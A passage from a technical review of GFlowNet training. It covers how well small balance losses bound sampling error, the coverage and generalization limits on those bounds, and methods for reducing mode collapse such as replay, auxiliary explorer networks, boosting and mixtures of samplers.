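FCS gave the opposite ranking. The trajectory balance sampler approached the target, and the unconstrained ones did not. The accuracy score is 100% for any sampler whose average reward exceeds the target's, so a sampler can score perfectly despite favouring high-reward objects too strongly.

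Da Silva and colleagues had reason to believe that some of the original FL and LED experiments omitted the constraint. The LED paper's main author confirmed to them by email that its code for the set task, which was based on the earlier FL code, had done so, and said that the remaining experiments were correct.

### Rare individual objects

All of these measures are averages over objects, samples or sets, so a large error on one rare object barely affects them. Suppose a sampler is exact on 7,200 test objects, except that it draws one of them a thousand times too often. If the log-rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between log-probability and log-reward falls only from 1 to about 0.997. FCS with 32 batches of 128 covers at most 4,096 objects. The set task, which picks 16 items out of 32, has about 600 million possible objects, so FCS leaves out more than 99.999% of them.

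One can use the backward estimate to check a particular object, within the limits of the estimate's noise. This doesn't help with objects that nobody has thought to check, which is a serious gap if a single bad object could do great harm. Drawing more samples helps only down to a certain frequency. If a sampler produces an object once in ten million draws on average, there is about a 90% chance that a million draws will not contain it, whether the correct rate is one in ten million or one in ten billion.

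## How much error can a small training loss hide?

Suppose there are only two objects, G and H, each with a reward of 1. The total reward Z is then 2, and an exact sampler draws each object half the time. A network is trained with trajectory balance on trajectories from its own policy, which initially draws G almost every time. Suppose also that every batch contains only G. The loss on these batches is zero when the learned Z times the probability of G equals 1, so the network can reach zero loss by still drawing G almost every time and setting Z to about 1. The total variation distance (TV) between the network's distribution and the target is then nearly 1/2, and the learned Z is about half the true value.

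The loss on H would reveal the error, but the sampler draws H so rarely that this loss hardly affects the average. If it draws H once in a million times, the log-ratio on H's trajectory is log(10<sup>−6</sup>), or about −13.8, and its square is 191. Averaged over the sampler's own draws, that comes to about 0.0002. More generally, a sampler can match the rewards within a region that holds a share f of the total reward and never leave that region. Its loss on its own draws is then zero, its learned Z is f times the true value, and its TV is 1 − f. Nobody knows the true Z, so the shortfall goes unnoticed, but if two runs settle on clearly different values of Z, at least one of them is wrong.

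A perfect sampler can also have a large loss. If the policies are exact but the learned Z is twice the true value, every trajectory has a loss of (log 2)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.48.

### The same loss does more harm near the start

Da Silva and colleagues, in the paper that introduced flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS), studied how one faulty step affects the samples. They start from a correctly balanced network with total flow Z and add a surplus δ to one step. The surplus flows on to the set D of finished objects that the sampler can reach after that step. A share Z/(Z + δ) of the sampler's draws therefore still follows the target p, and the remaining share δ/(Z + δ) goes to objects in D. This gives

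$$\frac{\delta}{Z+\delta}\Bigl(1-\sum_{x\in D}p(x)\Bigr)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{Z+\delta}\Bigl(1-\min_{x\in D}p(x)\Bigr)$$

The total variation distance equals the lower bound if the surplus spreads over D in the right proportions, and the upper bound if all of it goes to the least likely object in D.

For example, take a tree with two options at each of ten steps, so that it has 1,024 finished objects, each with a reward of 1. Now double the flow on a single step and leave everything after it correct. The detailed balance loss is 0.48 on that step and zero on every other, wherever the step is:

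| Step with doubled flow | Correct flow | Squared log-ratio on that step | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 512 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Fifth | 32 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Tenth | 1 | 0.48 | 0.001 |

An early step carries more flow, so an error of a given ratio there misdirects more of the samples. This holds for errors measured as ratios, as in the balance losses, but not for errors measured as amounts of flow. A surplus of 512 units gives a total variation distance of 0.33 if it all goes to one object, twice as much as when it spreads evenly over half the tree.

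Da Silva and colleagues also found that early in training, the detailed balance loss was spread unevenly along trajectories. On evolutionary trees and sets, most of it came from the early steps of each trajectory. They tried dividing each step's loss by the number of finished objects still reachable after it, so that no part of the trajectory would dominate. This reduced TV faster on those two tasks and made little difference on sequences and grids. The weighting may seem odd because it gives less weight to the steps where errors can do the most harm, and they acknowledge that they chose the weights heuristically.

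### What a small average loss guarantees

Hu and colleagues derive a bound from the average loss, the quantity that training minimizes. It limits the symmetric KL, which is the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. For trajectory balance, the proof has three steps:

1. The symmetric KL between the two distributions over finished objects is at most the symmetric KL between the two distributions over trajectories. The latter equals the sum over trajectories of (P<sub>F</sub>(τ) − P<sub>B</sub>(τ)) log(P<sub>F</sub>(τ)/P<sub>B</sub>(τ)), where P<sub>B</sub>(τ) is the target probability of the trajectory.
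2. The logarithm in this sum is the log-ratio h(τ) from the balance loss plus a constant that depends only on the error in the learned Z. The differences P<sub>F</sub>(τ) − P<sub>B</sub>(τ) add up to zero, so the constant cancels. A wrong Z alone therefore doesn't count as an error.
3. The remaining sum weights h(τ) by how much the two distributions differ at τ. Training instead averages h(τ)<sup>2</sup> over the trajectories it happens to draw. Converting one average into the other introduces a factor for how well training covers the places where the distributions differ.

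The result is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\le\;c\,\sqrt{2\,C\,L},\qquad C=\max_{\tau}\frac{|P_F(\tau)-P_B(\tau)|/c}{\mu(\tau)}$$

Here μ(τ) is the probability that training draws τ, and C is the coverage ratio. The constant c is the sum of |P<sub>F</sub>(τ) − P<sub>B</sub>(τ)| over all trajectories, which is at most 2. L is the average loss. Hu and colleagues define the loss as half the squared log-ratio, so L = 0.005 corresponds to a typical log-ratio of 0.1, or a mismatch of about 10%. TV is at most half the square root of the symmetric KL.

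| Coverage ratio at L = 0.005 | Symmetric KL at most | TV at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 400 or more | 4 or more | 1 (no information) |

These figures use c = 2, which is pessimistic when the two distributions are close, because c is twice the TV between the trajectory distributions. Substituting this into the bound and solving for TV gives at most √(2CL)/2, which is 0.05 at a coverage ratio of 1 and 0.5 at a ratio of 100. This version also becomes uninformative at a ratio of 400, so even a small loss guarantees nothing if coverage is poor enough.

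In the example with G and H, the coverage ratio is about 500,000 when training uses the sampler's own draws, and infinite if training never draws H. If a quarter of the training trajectories ended in H, the ratio would be only 2, and the average squared log-ratio would be about 48, so the error would be obvious from the loss.

Nobody can calculate the coverage ratio for a large space, because it depends on the target probability of every trajectory. The theorem therefore explains when a small loss is informative, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular sampler is accurate. It also applies to the true average loss over the training distribution, which we can only estimate from a finite set of trajectories.

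The bound is weaker for detailed balance, where the constant c can be as large as the sum of the average trajectory lengths under the two distributions. If trajectories average 20 steps under both, c can reach 40. At a loss of 0.005, the symmetric KL can then be as high as 4 even with a coverage ratio of 1, and the bound on TV is uninformative.

### Bounding the loss on every trajectory

Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, avoid the coverage ratio by assuming more about the loss. If the squared log-ratio is at most c² on *every* trajectory, including those that training never draws, then

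$$\mathrm{TV}\le 1-e^{-2c}$$

In this formula, c is the largest absolute log-ratio, not the constant from the previous bound. The forward flow of every trajectory is within a factor of e<sup>c</sup> of its backward flow. Summing over all trajectories shows that the learned Z is within the same factor of the true Z. Each trajectory's probability is therefore within a factor of e<sup>2c</sup> of its target, so the two distributions share at least a fraction e<sup>−2c</sup> of their probability. With c = 0.1, TV is at most about 0.18.

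This assumption also limits the error on rare objects, which a bound on TV does not. Summing over an object's trajectories shows that its probability is within a factor of e<sup>2c</sup> of the correct one, however unlikely the object is. When c = 0.1, the error is at most about 22%. A small average loss gives no comparable limit for each object, even with a moderate coverage ratio.

For detailed balance and flow matching, errors can accumulate over the maximum trajectory length n, so the bound on total variation (TV) becomes 1 − e<sup>−2nc</sup>. With 20 steps and c = 0.1, TV could be as high as 0.98.

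Checking every trajectory is impossible in a large space, so Lei and colleagues also give a test based on random samples. It uses m trajectories drawn from the target, by sampling a finished object and taking it apart with the backward policy, and n trajectories drawn from the trained sampler. If all of them have a squared log-ratio of at most c², then with confidence 1 − 2α

$$\mathrm{TV}\le e^{2c}-1+\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{m}+\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

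With c = 0.1, a thousand trajectories of each kind and 95% confidence, TV is at most 0.23, regardless of the number of objects. The last two terms allow for the small share of trajectories that the samples may have missed. In the example with G and H, about half of the target's trajectories end in H, so the sampler would fail the test almost immediately.

But the test needs draws from the target distribution, which is what a GFlowNet is supposed to provide. Lei and colleagues propose a version that draws from a chosen subset of objects. It certifies the proportions within the subset, but the result extends to the whole space only if the subset holds nearly all the reward and the learned Z matches the subset's total. Someone who has missed a mode doesn't know that the subset leaves out too much reward, and the learned Z still matches the subset's total.

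Lei and colleagues also prove that a sampler with a tiny TV can have an arbitrarily large loss. In their example, a sampler has learned a tree whose leaves all have equal reward, except for one with almost none. The reward of that leaf then rises to match the others. If there are 1,000 leaves and the sampler's flow to that leaf is a millionth of the new reward, TV is about 0.001, but the squared log-ratio on the trajectory to it is 191. One such trajectory in a batch can destabilize training and make the network forget modes it has already learned.

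They reduce these spikes by adding a background flow to both sides of the balance. In the example, a background of 1 unit lowers the squared log-ratio from 191 to 0.48. A background of 100 units lowers it to 0.0001, although the sampler still almost never draws the object. Lei and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens as the background grows, so modified losses are comparable only between runs that use the same background.

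Hu and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that neither is always tighter. Their bound needs only the average loss but depends on coverage. Lei and colleagues' main bound makes no coverage assumption but needs a limit on the loss of every trajectory.

### Does training reach a small loss?

*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) proved earlier convergence rates for flow matching and detailed balance. After T updates, the smallest squared gradient so far shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T for flow matching and 1/T<sup>1/3</sup> for detailed balance. Both results use different losses from the usual ones. Yu's flow matching loss, for example, squares the difference between inflow and outflow instead of the difference between their logarithms. A small gradient also means only that training has nearly stopped changing the network, and the samples may still be inaccurate.

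Hu and colleagues split the log-ratios into two parts. A small change to the parameters can shift the log-ratios only in certain patterns, and only the part that fits those patterns affects the gradient. For a table with a separate parameter for each flow, the other part is always zero. A table that has stopped improving therefore samples exactly in proportion to reward, provided that training covers the space and the other conditions hold. For a neural network, the other part can be nonzero even when the gradient is zero.

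Their convergence theorem uses a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. After T updates, the expected loss is at most a constant times (ε² + 1/T), and the expected symmetric KL is at most a constant times (ε + 1/√T), where ε bounds the invisible part. A hundred times more training reduces the second term tenfold but leaves ε unchanged. The theorem assumes that:

- the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, and its gradient estimates are unbiased with limited noise;
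- no visible pattern of imbalance has an arbitrarily weak effect on the gradient;
- the coverage ratio stays below a fixed limit throughout training, which the result for symmetric KL requires;
- the training distribution is fixed, or changes slowly enough that it doesn't undo the progress of each update.

The last assumption matters because most GFlowNets train partly on their own samples, so each update also changes which trajectories they train on next. Hu and colleagues suggest that a fixed share of exploratory steps, replay of earlier trajectories or delayed updates can help satisfy this assumption.

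A similar problem arises when a separate rule trains the backward policy, as in the pessimistic method of Jang and colleagues. Each change to the backward policy moves the solution that the forward policy is approaching. If the typical size of the changes shrinks faster than 1/t, the expected loss still falls to the level set by ε. If it shrinks like 1/t<sup>3/2</sup> or faster, the loss also falls at the original rate. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about coverage, conditioning and drift still need to be checked for neural networks in practice.

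### Two actions that a network cannot tell apart

Further training can't remove the error in the graph neural network described earlier, which must add either of two edges with equal probability, whatever the rewards. Such a network repeatedly updates each node's features using those of its neighbours. It can't distinguish more than the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a standard procedure that repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and its neighbours' labels until this separates no more nodes. If all the nodes in a graph start with the same label and have the same number of neighbours, they will still share a label at the end, so the network can't distinguish one possible new edge from another.

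Da Silva and colleagues confirmed this on four test cases built from eight-node graphs in which every node has three neighbors. In each case, the two edges led to different graphs, with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The L1 error, here equal to the TV, stayed at 0.4 throughout training. The same network can learn any distribution over trees if it builds them one edge at a time, so the problem depends on the kind of object.

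Here, the error shows up in the loss. The best possible estimate of Z leaves log-ratios of +1.1 and −1.1 on the two trajectories, so the average squared log-ratio never falls below 1.2. The gradient at that estimate is still zero, because the two log-ratios can only move up or down together. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the whole imbalance is in the invisible part. In a large problem, it would be hard to tell whether the loss has stopped falling because of such a limit or because training is slow.

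Da Silva and colleagues address this by letting the policy look ahead. It computes features for the graph that each action would produce and uses them to choose an action. This version learned the correct probabilities in the test cases. They prove that a look-ahead policy can represent every distribution the standard policy can, and some that it can't. The look-ahead policy still fails if the network can't distinguish the resulting graphs either. The policy with a memory, described earlier, is another way to separate such actions.

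### Objects that training never visits

The bounds above guarantee little about objects outside the training data. Yu gives a number of training trajectories that is sufficient for a chosen accuracy (a sample complexity), and it grows in proportion to the number of states times the maximum trajectory length. For the space of 10<sup>16</sup> molecules, that is far more trajectories than any run could collect. GFlowNets that learn from a million molecules must therefore rely on generalization, the network's ability to infer flows for states it hasn't seen.

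da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, constructed a case where this is impossible. The objects are sets of a fixed size, and each item contributes its own factor to the reward. The training scheme never adds item 1. If sets contain 3 of 32 items, about 91% of them don't include item 1, so training can cover more than nine-tenths of the space without learning anything about that item. In their experiment, the network failed to learn the target even after training on trajectories that covered 90.6% of the sets. It succeeded when training used its own policy with occasional random steps.

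Such a network can produce the missing objects far too often as well as too rarely. In the example of G and H, if training uses a fixed collection of trajectories that all end in G, the loss is zero whenever the learned Z times the probability of G equals 1. A sampler that draws G once in a thousand times and H the other 999 meets this condition with Z = 1,000. Training on the sampler's own draws would quickly expose this error.

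Da Silva and Souza's group also prove a bound on TV that grows with the square root of the average squared log-ratio times a factor for the mismatch between the training distribution and an even spread over all objects. That factor is infinite if training leaves out even one object. They caution that an even spread isn't necessarily the best training distribution, because the bound ignores how hard it is to reduce the loss.

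They obtained more encouraging results with PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit a model's average error on new data to its error on the training data plus a penalty for how far training has moved the parameters from a starting distribution. They drew 30,000 independent trajectories, used 60% of them to choose the starting distribution and calculated the bounds on the rest. On sets, bags, sequences and DNA strings, this gave the first bounds for GFlowNets below the trivial value of 1. The bounds apply to the average FCS on new trajectories from the same fixed source, so they give little information about regions that the source rarely reaches. Ordinary training doesn't meet their assumptions because each trajectory depends on earlier ones.

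Their other bounds indicate that, with a fixed number of trajectories, generalization is harder to guarantee when objects take more steps to construct, each step has more options, or the target is concentrated on few objects. A larger reward exponent usually makes the target more concentrated.

Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, tested how networks generalize using the 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes in two colours, few enough to compute every probability exactly. The hardest of their three rewards depends on groups of four connected nodes, and the easiest depends only on the number of nodes of each colour. They made the test set difficult by withholding chosen graphs of at least six nodes along with every graph that the sampler could build from them, so a network can't do well just by copying the values of closely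 related graphs.

Atanackovic and Bengio trained networks directly on the correct flows and policies, which separates the difficulty of learning these functions from the difficulty of GFlowNet training. They also compared how easily networks fit the true policy, a policy computed from shuffled rewards, and random numbers. A network can fit random numbers only by memorizing them, so if it fits a policy more easily, that is evidence that the policy has a pattern the network can use. They conclude that the flows have an underlying structure that helps networks generalize. But as they acknowledge, training on the correct flows gives the network some information about the test set, because the flows out of a training state include the rewards of withheld graphs.

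Part of the difficulty comes from the construction process rather than the reward, since learning was only slightly easier when every graph had the same reward. Atanackovic and Bengio also found that GFlowNets are sensitive to training on fixed data or on trajectories from another policy. This limits the advantage of balance losses over methods that need importance weights, because the training distribution affects what the network learns about unvisited objects, even though it doesn't change the correct solution. The reward that the networks implicitly learned was more robust to changes in the training distribution.

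*On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024) defines a GFlowNet as stable if changing every reward by less than a small amount changes each trajectory's probability by less than a fixed multiple of that amount. An exact sampler with a fixed backward policy is stable when the two reward functions have the same total, Z. Each trajectory's probability is R(x)/Z times its backward probability, so it changes by at most the change in reward divided by Z. Hu and colleagues note that the paper's stability result makes the same assumptions, including a perfectly minimized trajectory balance loss. The result therefore doesn't establish that a partly trained network will respond smoothly to small errors in the reward.

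## Why do trained samplers miss high-reward regions, and what helps?

A GFlowNet learns only from the trajectories used in training, and it usually generates most of them itself. Regions it rarely reaches therefore contribute almost nothing to its training, even if its errors there are large.

### How a sampler limits its own training data

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, explain this feedback loop by dividing the trajectories into a set A, which ends in the high-reward regions that are easy to reach, and a set B, which contains the rest. If training draws trajectories from a distribution Q, the average loss is

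$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L]=Q(A)\,\mathbb{E}[L\mid A]+Q(B)\,\mathbb{E}[L\mid B]$$

The network usually fits A first, so the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving the error on B multiplied by Q(B). If the sampler reaches B once in 10,000 draws and each update uses 16 trajectories, about 624 of every 625 updates contain no samples from B. Updates that raise the probability of A's trajectories also lower the probability of B's wherever the two branch from the same state, so Q(B) often falls further.

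Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of GFlowNets*, point out that the time it takes to find a missing mode grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the way to it. If the path includes five steps that the policy takes 1% of the time each, one trajectory in ten billion follows it. Doubling the batch only halves the number of updates needed to sample it.

### A chain of 100 states

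Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, show the loop in a simple problem. A walk starts at the first of 100 states. At each state it either exits or advances to the next one, and at the last state it can only exit. The object is the state where it exits. The reward is 101 at the first and last states and 1 at each of the 98 states between, so the total reward Z is 300. An exact sampler exits at each of the two end states about 34% of the time.

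Each object has only one trajectory, and Malek and colleagues used a table with a separate parameter for each state, so differences in path counts or a limited network can't cause a failure. The far end is hard to reach because an untrained policy that exits half the time must advance 99 times in a row to get there, which has a probability of about 10<sup>−30</sup>. Half of its walks exit at the first state, where the reward is 101 times that of the next state, so training makes exiting there more likely.

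If a sampler fits the rewards up to some state and never goes further, its loss on its own trajectories can be zero, as with G and H in the previous section:

| Last state reached | Learned Z | Probability of exiting at the first state | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 101 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 11th | 111 | 91% | 0.63 |
| 51st | 151 | 67% | 0.50 |
| 99th | 199 | 51% | 0.34 |
| 100th | 300 | 34% | 0 |

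In the experiment by Malek and colleagues, a sampler trained on its own trajectories first reached the far end after about 190,000 of them and had not converged after 200,000. The untrained policy had no realistic chance of reaching the end in that many attempts, so the sampler must have gradually learned to exit less often in the middle, where the correct exit probability is below 1%. This is slow because most trajectories never leave the first state. They report that two standard remedies, occasional random steps and a more even (tempered) policy, were not enough.

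### Replaying high-reward objects

A replay buffer stores trajectories from earlier in training and mixes them into later batches. Many versions favour those with high rewards. In the chain, a buffer could include the first successful walk in many later batches, rather than relying on the sampler to repeat it by chance. This helps the sampler learn from rare finds and retain them, but until a walk reaches the far end, the buffer has nothing from there to replay.

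Younis and colleagues tested evolution-guided GFlowNets, which rely heavily on such a buffer. One network learns by gradient descent, while a population of others changes through mutation and recombination. Each member of this population adds its 64 highest-reward trajectories out of 1,024 to a buffer that keeps the best 1,000, and half the replayed trajectories come from the top tenth of the buffer. On a grid with 1,023 isolated peaks, only this method found them all, with populations of up to eight networks. It did worse with larger populations because the total number of trajectories was fixed, so the learning network took fewer steps. The comparison may understate the method's performance, since Younis and colleagues had to adapt it to much larger batches. After one mutation, 1,024 samples from a network contained only two distinct objects.

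They also ran their other methods with and without an ordinary replay buffer that supplied half of each batch. On the grids, removing the buffer changed neither the ranking of the methods nor the effect of adding networks. On a plant-breeding task, removing it reduced the modes found by 5–7% for three methods and increased them by 7% for the fourth. These results only weakly support replay as a general remedy for mode collapse.

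A buffer full of high-reward objects also leaves fewer updates for lowering the probability of mediocre ones, and it could introduce extra selection.

### A second network for exploration

Another approach is to train a second GFlowNet whose only job is to supply useful trajectories. Malek and colleagues reward this auxiliary network for trajectories on which the main network has a high loss:

$$R_{\text{aux}}=R+\lambda L_{\text{main}}$$

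The coefficient λ keeps the two terms on a similar scale. In each iteration, both networks generate trajectories. The main network trains on all of them with the ordinary reward, so its target stays the same. The auxiliary network trains on its own trajectories with the modified reward. As the main network's loss falls in a region, the modified reward there falls too, and the auxiliary network samples that region less often.

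Malek and colleagues compared this with plain trajectory balance and with sibling-augmented GFlowNets, whose second network gets a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Their reported distances on grids appear to be averages over cells, because those for plain training shrink in exact proportion to the number of cells. On that reading, they correspond to the following total variation distances:

| Grid | Plain trajectory balance | Sibling network | Loss-guided network |
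|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A sampler stuck on one of four equal peaks would have a distance of 0.75, and one stuck on one of sixteen would have 0.94. On all but the smallest grid, plain training thus seems to have stayed at the first peak it found. Both kinds of second network fixed this, and they differed by no more than the variation across runs.

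The loss-guided network did better than the sibling network on strings of balanced parentheses, written as bits. Malek and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar string may already have a low loss because the main network has generalized to it, so a novelty bonus wastes trajectories there. They drew 16,000 strings from each trained sampler and counted the distinct valid ones:

| Length | Valid strings | Plain trajectory balance | Sibling network | Loss-guided network |
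|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,430 | 23 | 473 | 1,425 |
| 24 | 208,012 | 15,309 | 7,387 | 7,770 |
| 32 | 35 million | 23 | 4,392 | 7,805 |
| 48 | 1.3 trillion | 54 | 35 | 7,553 |

Plain training found twice as many strings as the loss-guided sampler at length 24, probably because it drew twice as many samples rather than because it sampled better. If drawn uniformly from the valid strings, 16,000 samples would contain about 15,400 distinct strings, and 8,000 would contain about 7,850. The expected number for 8,000 draws at length 16 is also close to 1,425. Plain training did fail at the other lengths, where nearly all its samples were invalid.

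On causal graphs with 13 variables, the loss-guided method averaged 63.0 wrong edges, compared with 63.3 for the sibling method and 64.2 for plain training, with standard deviations of 3 to 4.5. These differences are too small to support Malek and colleagues' claim that the loss-guided method has a clear advantage from nine variables upward.

A high loss can also mean that the main network samples an object too often, and a loss isn't measured in the same units as a reward. *Avoid What You Know* therefore gives the second network a more specific target. Its method, adaptive complementary exploration (ACE), estimates the main network's flow to an object, which is the learned Z times the probability of producing it. An object is under-allocated if this flow is less than a fraction α of its reward. The second network should sample only under-allocated objects, in proportion to R(x)<sup>β</sup>.

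Suppose the main sampler on the chain covers everything except the far end. The explorer's target then contains only that state, so with β = 1 its total flow is 101, compared with 199 for the main sampler. ACE weights the two sources of training trajectories by these totals, so the explorer's trajectories get about a third (101/300) of the weight in the main sampler's loss. This weight falls as the main sampler improves. In the ideal equilibrium with α at or below 1, the main sampler is exact and the explorer's total flow is zero.

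The random-walk and peptide experiments used α = 0.2, so an object that receives 25% of its correct flow no longer counts as under-allocated, and the rest of the correction has to come from the main sampler's own draws. ACE can also misclassify objects that have many construction orders, because it estimates the flow from a single random dismantling of the object.

ACE learned the target distributions on grid and random-walk tasks faster than random exploration, the sibling method, and an earlier loss-guided method called Adaptive Teachers. On a peptide task, it found about ten times as many distinct sequences with a predicted antimicrobial activity of at least 95%.

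### Training a new sampler on the remaining reward

Boosted GFlowNets also use more than one network but train them in sequence. After training the first network, Dall'Antonia and colleagues freeze it and estimate R̂(x), the part of each object's reward that its flow accounts for. The next network, called a booster, trains on the residual R(x) − R̂(x), and the process can repeat. To draw a sample, one picks a network with probability proportional to its learned Z and runs it.

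If the first network covers the first 99 states of the chain, the residual is 0 at those states and 101 at the far end. Exiting early then gives a booster almost no reward, so training should push it to walk further. Once the booster always goes to the end, its Z is 101. Sampling from the first network with probability 199/300 and from the booster with probability 101/300 gives every state its correct probability.

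The residual approach has a numerical problem when the frozen networks give an object more flow than its reward, because the residual is then negative and has no logarithm. The flow-additive alternative adds the old flow to the new network's flow and compares the sum with the full reward. This avoids the negative number, but a new network can only add flow, so it can't remove the excess.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested the flow-additive version on a 31 × 31 grid, where a walk takes exactly 30 steps and the target has several separate regions. All versions trained for 10,000 epochs in total. If their distances are also averages over cells, the results without random exploration are roughly these total variation distances:

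| Target | One network | Two networks | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concentric rings | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Two half-moons | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Eight Gaussian peaks | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The first booster removed most of the error on rings and half-moons, and adding a third network made little difference. The eight peaks remained difficult, and adding random exploratory steps to a single network helped there as much as boosting did.

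Flow-additive boosting did not always find more distinct high-scoring peptides than a single network, although Dall'Antonia and colleagues say that boosting did so in every condition. When 30% of training steps were random, a single network found 4,958 on average over five runs, two networks with residual training found 59,787, and two with flow-additive training found 163. Results also varied widely between runs. With 10% random steps, the single network averaged 70,363 with a standard deviation of 104,681. Residual training seems better than ordinary training on this task, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

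Boosting also takes more computation with each added network, because estimating R̂(x) requires taking the object apart with every frozen backward policy. Sequences built from left to right are an exception, since they can be taken apart in only one way.

### Correcting one policy asymmetrically

Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, try to obtain the same exploration without a second network. They start from the fact that a sampler can reduce its average loss in two ways. It can correct the errors on the trajectories it draws, or it can stop drawing the trajectories that have errors. The full gradient of the average loss includes both effects:

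$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim Q}[L(\tau)]=\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\nabla L(\tau)]+\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L(\tau)\,\nabla\log Q(\tau)]$$

Standard GFlowNet training uses only the first term. Adding the second would push the sampler away from the regions it still has to learn. Dall'Antonia and colleagues reverse the sign of the second term and apply it only to trajectories that get too little flow. They call the method negative REINFORCE dynamics, after the REINFORCE algorithm, which uses the same kind of term.

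We can see why the restriction matters by calculating how strongly each rule pushes a drawn trajectory's probability up or down. Let δ be the log-ratio of forward to backward flow, and suppose training uses the sampler's own trajectories. Standard training pushes with strength −2δ, and the second term contributes δ<sup>2</sup>, with a sign that depends on the rule:

| Log-ratio δ | Standard training | Full gradient | Reversed term everywhere | Reversed term only if δ < 0 |
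|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (5% of the required flow) | +6 | −3 | +15 | +15 |
| −0.1 (90% of the required flow) | +0.2 | +0.19 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| +3 (20 times the required flow) | −6 | −15 | +3 | −6 |

The full gradient makes a badly under-sampled trajectory even rarer. Reversing the second term everywhere fixes this, but it makes a badly over-sampled trajectory more common, and training can settle on a wrong distribution. The restricted version avoids both problems. It also acts almost like standard training when errors are small, because δ<sup>2</sup> shrinks faster than δ.

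Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that the method converges to the target when every trajectory has its own parameter and the sampler trains on its own draws. They also prove that it is faster than trajectory balance for a one-parameter family of distributions. Both results apply to exact averages over all trajectories. In practice, the extra term applies only to trajectories in the batch, so it strengthens the response to rare finds but does not produce them. The experiments therefore kept random steps in training.

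On a two-ring target, the method's final estimated TV was 0.110, compared with 0.639 for trajectory balance. It had the lowest average TV of all the methods tested, including ACE, Adaptive Teacher and sibling networks, on all four grid targets, although its results overlapped with those of sibling networks on the eight peaks. Each method had the same number of policy updates, so methods with two networks had half as many training iterations. On the rings and half-moons, the method was also ahead for much of the recorded running time.

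The peptide comparison used four runs for each method. Every 100 policy updates, the researchers drew 1,000 sequences without exploratory steps and added any new qualifying sequences to the count:

| Method | Distinct qualifying peptides (geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| Negative REINFORCE dynamics | 11,637 |
| ACE | 2,674 |
| Linex (an asymmetric balance loss) | 953 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 218 |
| Trajectory balance | 111 |
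| Sibling network | 81 |

The new method's average lead over ACE was more than fourfold, but ACE won one of the four runs, so the average overstates how reliably the new method wins. Other tasks compared the average log-reward of the best 200 objects each method found. ACE scored highest on all four sequence tasks with more than two symbols, and plain trajectory balance scored highest on both multiset tasks, though by margins smaller than the variation between runs. A single policy can therefore get much of the benefit of a second network, but second networks still sometimes find better objects.

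### Populations on a fixed budget

If one policy misses a mode, running more copies of it in parallel won't help much, because they all draw from the same distribution. Independently trained policies may also settle on the same easy modes. Younis and colleagues therefore train K networks together with a classifier that divides the objects among the networks.

For each object x, the classifier outputs K shares f<sub>1</sub>(x), …, f<sub>K</sub>(x) that add up to one. Network k trains on the reward R(x)f<sub>k</sub>(x). After training, one picks network k with probability proportional to its learned Z<sub>k</sub> and draws an object from it. The mixture's probability for x is then

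$$\sum_k\frac{Z_k}{\sum_j Z_j}\cdot\frac{R(x)f_k(x)}{Z_k}=\frac{R(x)}{\sum_j Z_j}$$

The shares cancel out, so any division of the objects gives the right mixture as long as each network matches its own target. The classifier learns to predict which network generated an object, so a network that happens to visit a region more often than the others gets a larger share of the reward there and specializes further. In a second version, each network also sends up to 128 of its 1,024 trajectories per update to the networks that the classifier assigns them to.

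Younis and colleagues compared the two versions against independent networks, networks that average their gradients and so act as one network with a larger batch, and the evolution-guided method. They tested on ten-dimensional grids with six kinds of reward. Every population, from 2 to 64 networks, had the same total budget of 262 million trajectories, so each network got 128,000 updates in a population of two but only 4,000 in a population of 64.

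As the population grew, the two mixture methods generally found more modes, while independent and gradient-averaging networks tended to find fewer. The difference was greatest on two landscapes whose modes follow a hidden arithmetic rule instead of lying close together. There the baselines lost up to nine-tenths of their modes as the population grew, while the mixture method with exchange kept its coverage.

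Adding members didn't help any method on the landscape with 1,023 isolated peaks. The grid has about 1.1 trillion cells, so 262 million draws spread evenly over it would hit a peak 0.24 times on average. Dividing the space among networks can reduce duplicated effort, but it provides no information about where the first peak is.

These gains are for trajectory balance, and they depend on the training loss. With subtrajectory balance, independent networks on one of the arithmetic landscapes found 91 million modes with two members and 82 million with 64, and all four methods were within 7% of each other with 64 members. With detailed balance, the exchange version found fewer modes than every other method at every population size on that landscape. Part of the mixture's benefit therefore comes from correcting a weakness of trajectory balance when each network gets few updates.

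The goal of the plant-breeding task is to find combinations of gene variants that meet a target. With 64 networks, the exchange version found 39% of the 1,024 optima, compared with 31% for independent networks and 20% for gradient-averaging networks. The mixture without exchange did about as well as the independent networks.

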